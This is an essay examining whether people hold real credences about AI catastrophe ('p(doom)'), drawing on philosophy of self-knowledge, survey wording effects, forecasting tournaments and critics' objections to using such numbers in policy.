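Tang has counterexamples, too, to the suggestion that we can identify a person's credence by asking how strongly his evidence supports the claim. Someone may be 70 percent confident of something that a reliable friend told him years ago, even though he has forgotten the conversation and has no other evidence. Tang also describes a trainee doctor who is unsure whether a patient's tumour is benign. Like the meteorologist impaired by a drug, the doctor knows that his evidence points strongly one way or the other but can't tell which, and his credence that the tumour is benign stays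 at about 0.5.

Ana could be in a similar position. Suppose she is unsure how to judge the evidence about AI, and has credence 0.75 that it supports a probability of 5 percent and 0.25 that it supports 25 percent. Her credence in doom may then be

0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10,

although she is certain that 10 percent is not what the evidence supports. If someone asks for "the probability of doom", she needs to know whether they want her view of the evidence or her own degree of confidence.

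Credal expressivists can answer that in everyday speech "10 percent likely" expresses the speaker's own confidence. Tang replies that the speaker then isn't making a judgement about the world, so Evans's idea gets no support. That is a good objection to using Evans's idea as a complete theory of self-knowledge, but Ana can still learn her credence from her own words.

### Whether "10 percent" could be wrong

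The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* calls people infallible about a mental state if they can't be wrong when they believe they are in it, and omniscient about it if being in it is enough for them to know that they are. Some philosophers still see a very close connection between mental states and our knowledge of them. On the view in *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, for instance, the facts about our mental states themselves justify our beliefs about them, so we don't depend on inner perceptions that could mislead us.

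But justification doesn't guarantee an exact number. *Introspection and Belief* (2021) distinguishes infallible beliefs about one's own mind from informative ones, and argues that people form the informative ones much as they form beliefs about the outside world. Ana could hardly be wrong that doom seems to her the way it now seems, but she learns little about her credence from that. Her belief that her credence is 0.10 and not 0.07 is informative, and it could easily be wrong. Tang likewise thinks people often know their credences only roughly.

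Doubts about a credence can even seem to change it. *Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (Parent, 2025) discusses a problem that goes back to David Hume. Suppose a woman thinks her credence in rain is 0.95, but is only 90 percent sure of this and thinks it might be 0.5 instead. If she averages the two figures, she gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. She may then doubt that figure too, and so on. The same reasoning could raise Ana's figure above 0.1 if she suspects that her real credence is higher.

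Parent's partial solution applies when someone says "The probability of rain is 0.95" as a kind of reflex. A psychological law then ensures that the words express her own judgement, so hearing herself say them can give her a reason to be certain of her credence. This is unlikely to help Ana, who probably had to think before she chose a number. She might, for example, have guessed the probabilities of three steps that would lead to doom and multiplied them to get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Her guesses imply that number, but she may be less confident of doom than that. If she still thought doom was less likely than drawing one of five marked balls out of 100, her credence would be below 0.05, whatever the multiplication gave.

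Ana's sincere report of "10 percent" therefore doesn't constitute her credence. If it did, she couldn't sincerely report the wrong number or discover later that she had been less worried than she said. Some credal expressivists hold that believing there is a 10 percent chance of doom is the same as having a credence of 0.1. Even if they are right, the belief is different from the sentence that expresses it.

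Ana's words are good but fallible evidence of her credence. They don't depend on what money would be worth to her, as a ticket on extinction does, or mainly on how bad she thinks doom would be, as her dread does. They are stronger evidence if she also matches doom with about 10 balls out of 100, matches no doom with about 90, and gives similar answers to reworded questions. These checks may not separate a credence of 0.10 from one of 0.08. But for Ana and Ben to have the same credence, one of them would have to be wrong about their own by a factor of 100, or both by smaller factors. An error that large should show when they compare doom with drawing one of five marked balls.

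## Whether people hold a credence in AI catastrophe before they are asked (2022 to 2026)

Ana can be wrong about her credence only if she has one. Suppose she had read about AI and sometimes worried about it, but had never put a number on the danger until a pollster asked for her p(doom) and she said "10 percent". Her answer could have come about in three ways:

- Stored: she already had a credence of about 0.1 and simply reported it, as she would report her shoe size.
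- Unspoken: she was already more confident of doom than of some things and less confident of it than of others, and she found a number to match. Most people can say whether their kitchen has more chairs than windows, though the thought has never crossed their minds.
- Made up: nothing about her favoured 10 percent over 0.1 percent until she heard the question. She took a number from whatever came to mind, or from hints in the question.

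Each hypothesis may be true of different people. They make different predictions:

| | Same question later, no new evidence | New wording, same event | Odds instead of percentages | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | Same number | Same number | "10 percent" becomes "1 in 10" | Fits the number, even before the question |
| Unspoken | Similar number | Small changes | The number may change, but not its rank among other risks | Roughly fits the number, even before the question |
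| Made up | Different number, unless she remembers the first | Large changes | Large changes, in rank as well | Fits the number only if she starts acting on it |

People can work out an answer on the spot without making it up. Most people have to calculate 17 × 24, but they get 408 every time they do it correctly. If Ana arrived at about 10 percent whenever and however anyone asked, she was disposed to give that answer all along, and a functionalist could count that disposition as part of her credence. The third hypothesis is a problem for p(doom) only if the answer depends on incidental details of when or how the question is asked.

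### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse reported on people who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, they gave answers in 1960 that matched those from 1956 about as well as those from 1958. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the match should have been worse over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest were answering more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

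Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce much the same pattern among people whose opinions were stable. A man who wants the government to build some houses but not most of them might agree with the statement one year and disagree the next without changing his view, because neither answer quite fits it.

Probability questions produce their own kind of non-attitude. When surveys ask about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, a surprising number of people write "50 percent". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that the excess of 50s disappeared when people chose from a list of probabilities instead of writing their own. Apparently some people write 50 as in "fifty-fifty", to mean they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin and Carman, in *Measuring risk perceptions*, therefore asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the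 next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances.

A few people who answer 50 percent because they have no opinion could distort a survey about AI catastrophe. If ten of 100 researchers do this and the other 90 answer 5 percent, the median is still 5 percent but the mean is 9.5 percent. Without a question like Bruine de Bruin and Carman's, nobody can tell those ten from researchers who think the chances are even.

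### How wording changed researchers' answers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers included four questions about the worst outcomes. Each researcher received one of the first three, chosen at random, and the fourth went to nearly everyone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
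| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The time limit in the third question should lower the answers if it changes them at all, and the mean is lower. The second result is odder, because any catastrophe that results from losing control of AI also results from AI advances, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet the median answer for the second is twice as high, and a gap this large between the means would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 surveys. The 2022 survey, with about 150 answers to each question, had the same two medians.

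Each researcher saw only one of these questions, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the second group was simply more pessimistic. Its estimates were probably higher because the words "inability to control" bring a particular story to mind, and a story can make an event seem more probable, as it does for people who think Linda is likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This counts against the view that researchers look up a stored number. It is consistent with their having an unspoken opinion or making up an answer, though one might expect made-up answers to differ by more than this.

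For the fourth question, researchers assumed that such AI would exist and divided 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad" includes extinction, but its mean probability was only 9 percent. The figure may be lower because the researchers also had to assign probability to good outcomes. The comparison isn't exact, since AI could cause a catastrophe before it outperformed people at everything.

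Wording had larger effects on questions closer to the researchers' own work. The combined forecast was 17 years away among researchers who named the year by which such AI would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. AI researchers presumably do have opinions about progress in AI, so sensitivity to wording is weak evidence that they have none about AI catastrophe.

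Still, some respondents had probably given AI catastrophe little thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey, found that many AI experts knew little about the core concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Their low figures could be guesses or could reflect a settled habit of distrusting dramatic predictions.

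### Two percent or one in 30 million

Research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found the largest effect of format. In the tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent.

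The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X", after giving examples that included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2 percent (1 in 50).

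Someone with a stored credence of 0.02 would have written 50, so the first hypothesis looks false, at least for most of the public. Choosing between the other two is harder because the organisers changed two things at once. People mostly meet odds in connection with rare events such as lottery wins, so the format alone may suggest a tiny chance. But the examples also reminded people how small a probability can be. A better test would give some people the rare examples as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning) and other people more common examples as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a given number on a die).

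Many of the graduates may have thought all along that extinction from AI was possible but extremely unlikely, without knowing which number expresses that. Two percent is close to the smallest whole percentage, and 1 in 30 million also sounds tiny. Asking them to compare risks could show whether they had such an opinion. A 2 percent chance of extinction is far higher than a given person's chance of dying from lightning, while a 1 in 30 million chance is 100 times lower. If people ranked extinction below lightning in both formats, they had an opinion and the percentages misrepresented it, but if the ranking reversed between formats, they probably had no opinion.

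Ana's credence is 100 times Ben's, a small gap compared with a factor of 600,000. A member of the public who says "10 percent" in one survey may therefore be no more worried than one who says "1 in 1,000" in another. Specialists and superforecasters should be less affected, because many already had views and they are more used to probabilities, but it is unclear how much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also suggests that quantitative training might protect AI researchers, but doesn't test this.

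Practice can't help people much with estimating probabilities this small. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, points out that if people forecast many events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none will happen. Someone who said 1 percent and someone who said one in a million would never find out who was right.

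### Asking the same people again

The tournament's participants hardly changed their views once they had them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either the specialists or the superforecasters, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. In a smaller project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, concerned participants put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, almost exactly Ben's figure. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

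People who made up a new number each time they were asked would not hold to their answers this firmly. But they might make up a number once, write it down and then defend it for months. Stability after the first answer is good evidence that people have a credence now, but weaker evidence that they had one before they were first asked.

People surveyed again after a longer gap are less likely to be just repeating their earlier answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares forecasts that the same researchers made in 2016 and 2019, and finds no significant overall change. However, the probabilities they gave for fixed years changed significantly, while the years they gave for fixed probabilities did not. An average can also stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions.

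In a more recent panel, many individual forecasts shifted while the averages changed little. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. But 15 percent of the participants moved up by more than one level, and 11 percent moved down by more than one. The other 74 percent stayed within a level of their first forecast, though that is a loose measure of stability, since a single level separates electricity from agriculture. Some of the movement was surely a response to evidence, because AI advanced a great deal in those nine months. The question was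 also about AI's importance, not about catastrophe.

The same panel answered questions about catastrophe only once, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the chances rise to 1 percent and 10 percent. One group of people can produce figures like Ben's or like Ana's, depending on the date and the scenario. The questions describe different events and conditions, so the different answers are not a sign of instability. Under rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent for AI, as it should be. However, anyone who sees both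 questions can make the second answer fit the first, even if they made up the first.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, both before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. At the event, Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. Participants chose one of seven probability ranges, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. After the event, 61 percent chose the same range as before, 33 percent a higher one and 7 percent a lower one.

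People who already knew more about the subject were much less likely to change their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 75 percent kept the same estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept theirs and two lowered it. Before the event, however, people who knew more had not given significantly higher or lower estimates than people who knew less.

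We would expect this if newcomers had made up their first answers and better-informed people had not. But newcomers with real credences should also have moved more, because the arguments were new to them. A control group that heard an hour-long talk on something else would help separate the two explanations. If the newcomers in that group also changed their answers, new arguments about AI couldn't be the reason. Participants might also have remembered their first answer, or felt they should agree with the speaker.

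The ranges leave out a lot of detail. The lowest was "under 5%", so Ben could have gone from 0.1 percent to 4 percent without changing his answer. The median answer before the event was 40 to 60 percent, which Kestin and Soares labelled "roughly a coin flip". Some people may have chosen it to mean "no idea". Kestin and Soares did ask how confident people were in their estimates, and before the event only 17 percent were very or completely confident.

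### Philosophers who doubt that people have credences

Some philosophers think Ana has no credence even if her answers are perfectly stable. In 2014 Richard Holton argued that people can't form credences. On his view, someone can believe that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but this is an ordinary belief about a probability. The number is part of what the person believes, not a measure of how strongly they believe it.

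Holton's main evidence is that people reason badly with probabilities. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 women have breast cancer. A scan is positive for 9 of them and for 89 of the 990 women without cancer, so about 9 percent of the women with positive scans (9 of 98) have cancer. When researchers gave experienced physicians a problem like this as probabilities, fewer than one in ten got the right answer. About half did when the problem used numbers of women instead. Holton argues that if the mind worked with credences, the physicians should have found the first version easier, because it supplied the numbers they needed. The second version is easier because the arithmetic is simpler, which suggests that people were doing explicit arithmetic.

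People also tend to ignore uncertainty once they start reasoning. If they are told that an animal in a story is probably a dog, they think it about as likely to chew slippers as if they were told it is definitely a dog. Holton thinks this saves effort, since nobody could keep track of a probability for everything they believe. When the uncertainty is too important to ignore, people keep two possibilities in mind and plan for both, often without ranking them. On this account, Ana takes doom seriously and may believe its probability is 10 percent, but she doesn't have a 0.1 degree of confidence in it.

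Terence Horgan argued in 2017 that it is a myth that people have an exact numerical attitude towards nearly every claim they understand. His complaint is narrower than Holton's, and it is surely right, because nothing about Ana could make her credence 0.1 rather than 0.1000001.

The physicians' mistakes show that people are bad at combining stated probabilities, but people can be bad at this and still have degrees of confidence, just as someone bad at mental arithmetic can still tell a heavy suitcase from a light one. Holton sets aside unconscious systems such as those behind perception, so the monkeys that took a safe drink when they were unsure don't refute him. But he accepts that people say they are more confident of one thing than of another, and that such talk seems to describe the attitude itself. If Ana is more confident of doom than of drawing a marked ball from 100 when one is marked,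 but less confident of it than of drawing a marked ball when 50 are, she is already doing more than holding two possibilities open without ranking them. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply differently. They agree that the probability is part of what a person believes, but they say that "credence" refers to such a belief.

### Credences without exact values

A more modest answer to Horgan is that credences are real but imprecise. If the set of probability functions that represents Ana's state of mind gives doom values from 0.04 to 0.25, she might say "10 percent" one day and "7 percent" the next, because both are within her range and she has no basis for choosing between them. It would then be normal for her answers to vary while her state of mind stayed the same.

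The range can't be too wide, though. Some philosophers hold that a person with no relevant evidence should have a credence spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that in some cases such a person could not learn from experience. Suppose a woman's committee includes every probability of doom between 0 and 1, so that its members' odds cover every positive number. A worrying safety test result that is twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't doubles all the odds. But the doubled odds still cover every positive number, so the committee's range doesn't change. Rinard also objects that the view conflicts with plausible comparisons. For example, the woman would not be less confident of doom than of getting at least one head in 100 tosses of a fair coin.

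A separate dispute is whether a perfectly rational person may have imprecise credences. The statistician Peter Walley thought that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, disagrees, using two bets. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Together they are certain to gain $5. But if a person's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet's expected value to her ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and the second's from −$7.50 to $10. It seems she could reasonably refuse each bet in turn and so give up a certain $5. Elga argues that no good rule for imprecise credences avoids this. Even if he is right, his argument is about how rational people should be, and gives no reason to think that Ana's credence is exact.

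### Unstable answers and missing opinions

If a person's answer changes, she may have no credence, an imprecise one, or a fairly precise one that she reports badly. Her audience can also affect what she reports. One commenter on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested that knowing who was running the survey might have slightly influenced people's estimates.

To tell these cases apart, we need several answers from the same person. Suppose three people each answer three times, months apart and in different formats:

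| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Ben | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Dan | 10% | 0.0001% | 1% |

Ben's highest answer is four times his lowest, but Ana's lowest is 35 times Ben's highest. Neither has an exact number in mind, yet something lasting makes their answers differ. Dan's answers vary by a factor of 100,000. Either he holds no credence about AI catastrophe or he can't express it in numbers, and only asking him to compare it with other risks could show which.

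An experiment to separate the hypotheses could recruit people who have never thought about AI risk, AI researchers, and people who work on AI safety. It would need five parts:

1. Before mentioning probabilities, ask half of the participants how much a ministry with stated values should spend to halve the risk of doom. Ask the other half for their p(doom) first.
2. Ask for p(doom) as a percentage or as odds, with common or rare events as examples, and assign the four combinations at random.
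3. Have everyone compare doom with draws from an urn. Start some people with one marked ball in 10,000 and others with 5,000.
4. Repeat the questions after a month and after a year, in a different format. Ask whether people remember their earlier answers and what they have learned about AI since.
5. Ask the same questions about an invented technology that nobody can have an opinion about.

The fifth part shows what made-up answers look like. If answers about AI catastrophe shift with the format and the starting number as much as answers about the invented technology do, people are probably making them up too. If the numbers shift but the comparisons with the urn don't, people have an unspoken opinion but struggle to put it into numbers. If people have a stored credence, their answers should stay the same in every format, so someone who says "10 percent" in one should say "1 in 10" in another.

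The most informative participants are those who advise the ministry before anyone asks them for a probability. If their advice predicts the p(doom) they give a month later better than their advice about the invented technology does, they probably had an opinion about doom before they had a number for it. The same match would be much weaker evidence among people who give the number first, because they may have remembered it and advised the ministry accordingly.

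## The dispute over whether a p(doom) means anything (2023 to 2026)

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), and the two argued in writing instead. In November, Pinker reported in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander puts the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker called Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026).

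If that were literally true, Alexander would have a mood but no opinion about how likely extinction is. Yet Pinker also points out that these odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. He seems to intend the comparison to make the odds look absurd, which it can do only if they express how confident Alexander is. Pinker is then objecting that Alexander has no good reason to be so confident.

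The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already called such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments relying on these estimates, though they say they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against the term, p(doom) came to prominence after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI in 2023. Critics have since raised five main objections:

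| Objection | What it attacks | Needs the betting interpretation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Doom" is ambiguous | The meaning of the word "doom" | No |
| The estimates have no reference class, theory or track record behind them | Their justification, and their use in policy | No |
| Rival theories of AI fit the same data | Their justification | No |
| People state a number to show which group they belong to | Whether the statement is evidence of a credence | No |
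| Nobody can settle the claim or bet on it | Whether the number has any content | Yes |

### Which doom, and on what conditions

Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from another writer's phrase and asks which outcomes could be similarly bad. A p(doom) can depend heavily on the answer, because someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive could truthfully give extinction a probability near zero.

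An estimate's time period can also get lost when others repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent "within the next decade", then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, a period less than half as long.

A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor raises a less obvious ambiguity, which is whether a p(doom) takes into account people's efforts to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. An estimate of the risk that included their likely success would be low, but it wouldn't mean that deflecting the asteroid was unnecessary. Forecasters can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because people build the systems and companies try to make them controllable as part of making a good product.

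Suppose a woman gives doom a probability of 40 percent if companies race ahead and 2 percent if governments enforce a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is 80 percent likely. Her p(doom) is

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096.

Suppose a woman thinks doom is much less likely with a slowdown than without one, which gives her a strong reason to support a slowdown. A man who gives doom 10 percent either way has no such reason, yet the two could report almost the same overall number. Both have perfectly good credences, but a single figure leaves out how much each thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk, which is the part that matters for policy.

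People who use the term reply that words are no clearer. A climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call a risk "high" when one means a few percent and the other means that humanity will probably die. A p(doom) of 50 percent is alarming on any of the usual definitions, and one of 0.1 percent is much less so. This is a good reason to use rough figures when estimates are as far apart as Ana's and Ben's, but it gives little reason to compare 10 percent with 15.

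Even then, the figure doesn't quite measure alarm. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a number about a thousand times lower. Listeners could tell from Khan's figure roughly how likely she thought doom was, but they needed her other words to know how she felt about it.

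### Reference classes, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. An astronomer can use a theory and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one should occur. A forecaster with neither can point to a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI have none of these supports.

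Gold (2026) makes a similar point about Hubinger's figure in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. People hear a number from a senior researcher and assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

An event can be predictable without a precedent. The inhabitants of a planet that no large asteroid had ever struck could still calculate that one was about to destroy them, but they would need physics to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

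Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records could help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. When an event's true probability p is below 0.01, forecasting 0.01 instead adds an average of (0.01 − p)² to the Brier score. That is at most 0.0001, and if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it affects only one forecast in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show which forecaster was better.

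That number is so large partly because their two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, and every event had a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand events would usually be enough. But nobody has a thousand events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and skill at forecasting other things may not carry over. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but treats it as an open problem how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

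Some replies to Narayanan and Kapoor miss their point. One example is the charge, in the show notes for Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), that they misunderstand Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them in light of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecaster can have such a degree of belief, but they ask why anyone else should act on it.

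*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using these probabilities in policy. One reason to agree is that governments can't avoid decisions that depend on them. If a measure that would halve the risk of doom costs 1 unit, and avoiding doom is worth 1,000, a government should adopt it if the probability of doom, p, is above 0.002. If it refuses, it acts as though p were lower, whether or not any minister names a number. It doesn't need an exact figure either, because the measure is worth adopting at any credence between 0.01 and 0.2, though not at Ben's.

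Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that those who want the restriction bear the burden of proof. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Another reader asks in a comment whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what a credence is.

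### An estimate from survival stories

Some philosophers have tried to give reasons for a p(doom) by dividing it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
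- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom happens only if all four fail. To calculate its probability, they multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They use imaginary people to show how much the result can vary:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
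| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The percentage under each story is the chance that the story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their percentages for each story differ by only a factor of nine.

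Cappelen and colleagues argue that p(doom) should be at least about 5 percent. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of the two plateaus occurs. To keep her p(doom) below 5 percent, she must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau occurs, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues think that much confidence is hard to defend, given the difficulties they raise for both alignment and oversight.

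Their definition of doom differs from Ana's and Ben's. It covers extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy, over a few thousand years instead of 100. Small risks add up over the longer period. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years, so a high probability under their definition could be consistent with a much lower one under Ana's.

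The result also depends on the list of stories. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3 percent. Cappelen and colleagues allow for further stories but see no reason to think these would support the strong optimist.

Dividing the estimate shows what people disagree about, though it doesn't supply the missing reference class, since each part needs its own judgement. If Ana and Ben used this method and each gave all four stories the same chance, Ana's figure would be about 44 percent per story and Ben's about 82 percent. They could then argue about whether a ban on research would last, which is easier to discuss than doom in general.

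### Rival theories and the same data

Another objection concerns the evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both consider two theories of AI. On the first, doom has a probability of 0.5, and on the second it is practically impossible. Ana gives the first theory a credence of 0.2, so her p(doom) is 0.1. Ben gives it 0.002, so his is 0.001.

Suppose both theories predicted everything that has happened in AI so far equally well. Evidence that is equally likely under both theories leaves a person's odds unchanged, so Ana's remain 1 to 4 and Ben's 1 to 499, however much of it they collect. If an AI system finds thousands of software flaws, one of them may even see a dangerous ability where the other sees a chance to repair the flaws. By contrast, observations of an asteroid's path move everyone who accepts the same physics towards the same answer.

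This would explain why months of discussion have moved forecasters so little. But theories that predict different futures usually also differ on something that can be observed sooner. If ten independent experiments each gave a result twice as likely on the first theory, the odds on that theory would double ten times, rising 1,024-fold. Ana's p(doom) would become about 0.50 and Ben's about 0.34, making her one and a half times as confident as he is, down from 100 times.

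Much therefore depends on whether the two sides can agree in advance which results would count for which theory. Smaller disasters could supply some of these results. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10 percent of humanity. People can observe the smaller harms and learn from them about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

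If no such evidence turns up, Ana and Ben may never find out who is right. The objection still presupposes that they have different opinions, because it starts from the different credences they give the two theories.

### Numbers as badges

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that, in AI safety, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to "signal one's identity and commitment to the cause". Cosmos Institute also mentions people who adopt the term to show that they belong.

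A statement can have a clear meaning even if the speaker makes it for some reason other than believing it. Harford retells a story about King Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. The prediction was clear, and the king had good reason to worry about it, but it was no evidence of what the astrologer believed.

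If everyone in a group would say "at least 10 percent" whatever they believed, that answer would be poor evidence of their credences. Anonymous surveys help with this, and so do actions that require more sacrifice than talking. The same doubt applies to low numbers from people who gain standing by seeming unworried.

Some people find a high p(doom) unwelcome. Gowers had avoided thinking about extinction from AI, partly because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years and made no great effort to reduce it. He was treating a credence as something that would oblige him to act, which is hard to explain if people state such numbers only to show which group they belong to.

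### Claims that nobody can settle

Bookmakers and insurers lose money when their probabilities are wrong, so they have reason to improve them. Cosmos Institute objects that there is "no market to punish a mispriced P(doom) and no settlement date". Someone whose p(doom) is 30 percent can say she thought a good outcome more likely if AI goes well, and that she allowed for a bad one if it goes badly. Cosmos Institute concludes that such a claim can't be wrong about the world and so gives no information about it.

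But one race can't refute a 30 percent credence that a horse will win, either. The result can only make that credence more or less accurate, and the same is true of extinction. But a bookmaker sets odds on thousands of races, so his customers can check how often horses at given odds win. Cosmos Institute's point about track records is therefore a good one about how far to trust a p(doom).

To show that a p(doom) is meaningless, a critic needs the further premise that a credence is only a betting rate. Ana and Ben would both pay nothing for a bet that pays out on extinction, so on that view they don't disagree about how likely it is. A critic could instead follow Borel and refuse to assign a probability to anything that nobody can verify, but Borel was only restricting which judgements a bet could measure. Cosmos Institute grants that a p(doom) is a coherent degree of belief and describes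 the person who holds it, without making either argument.

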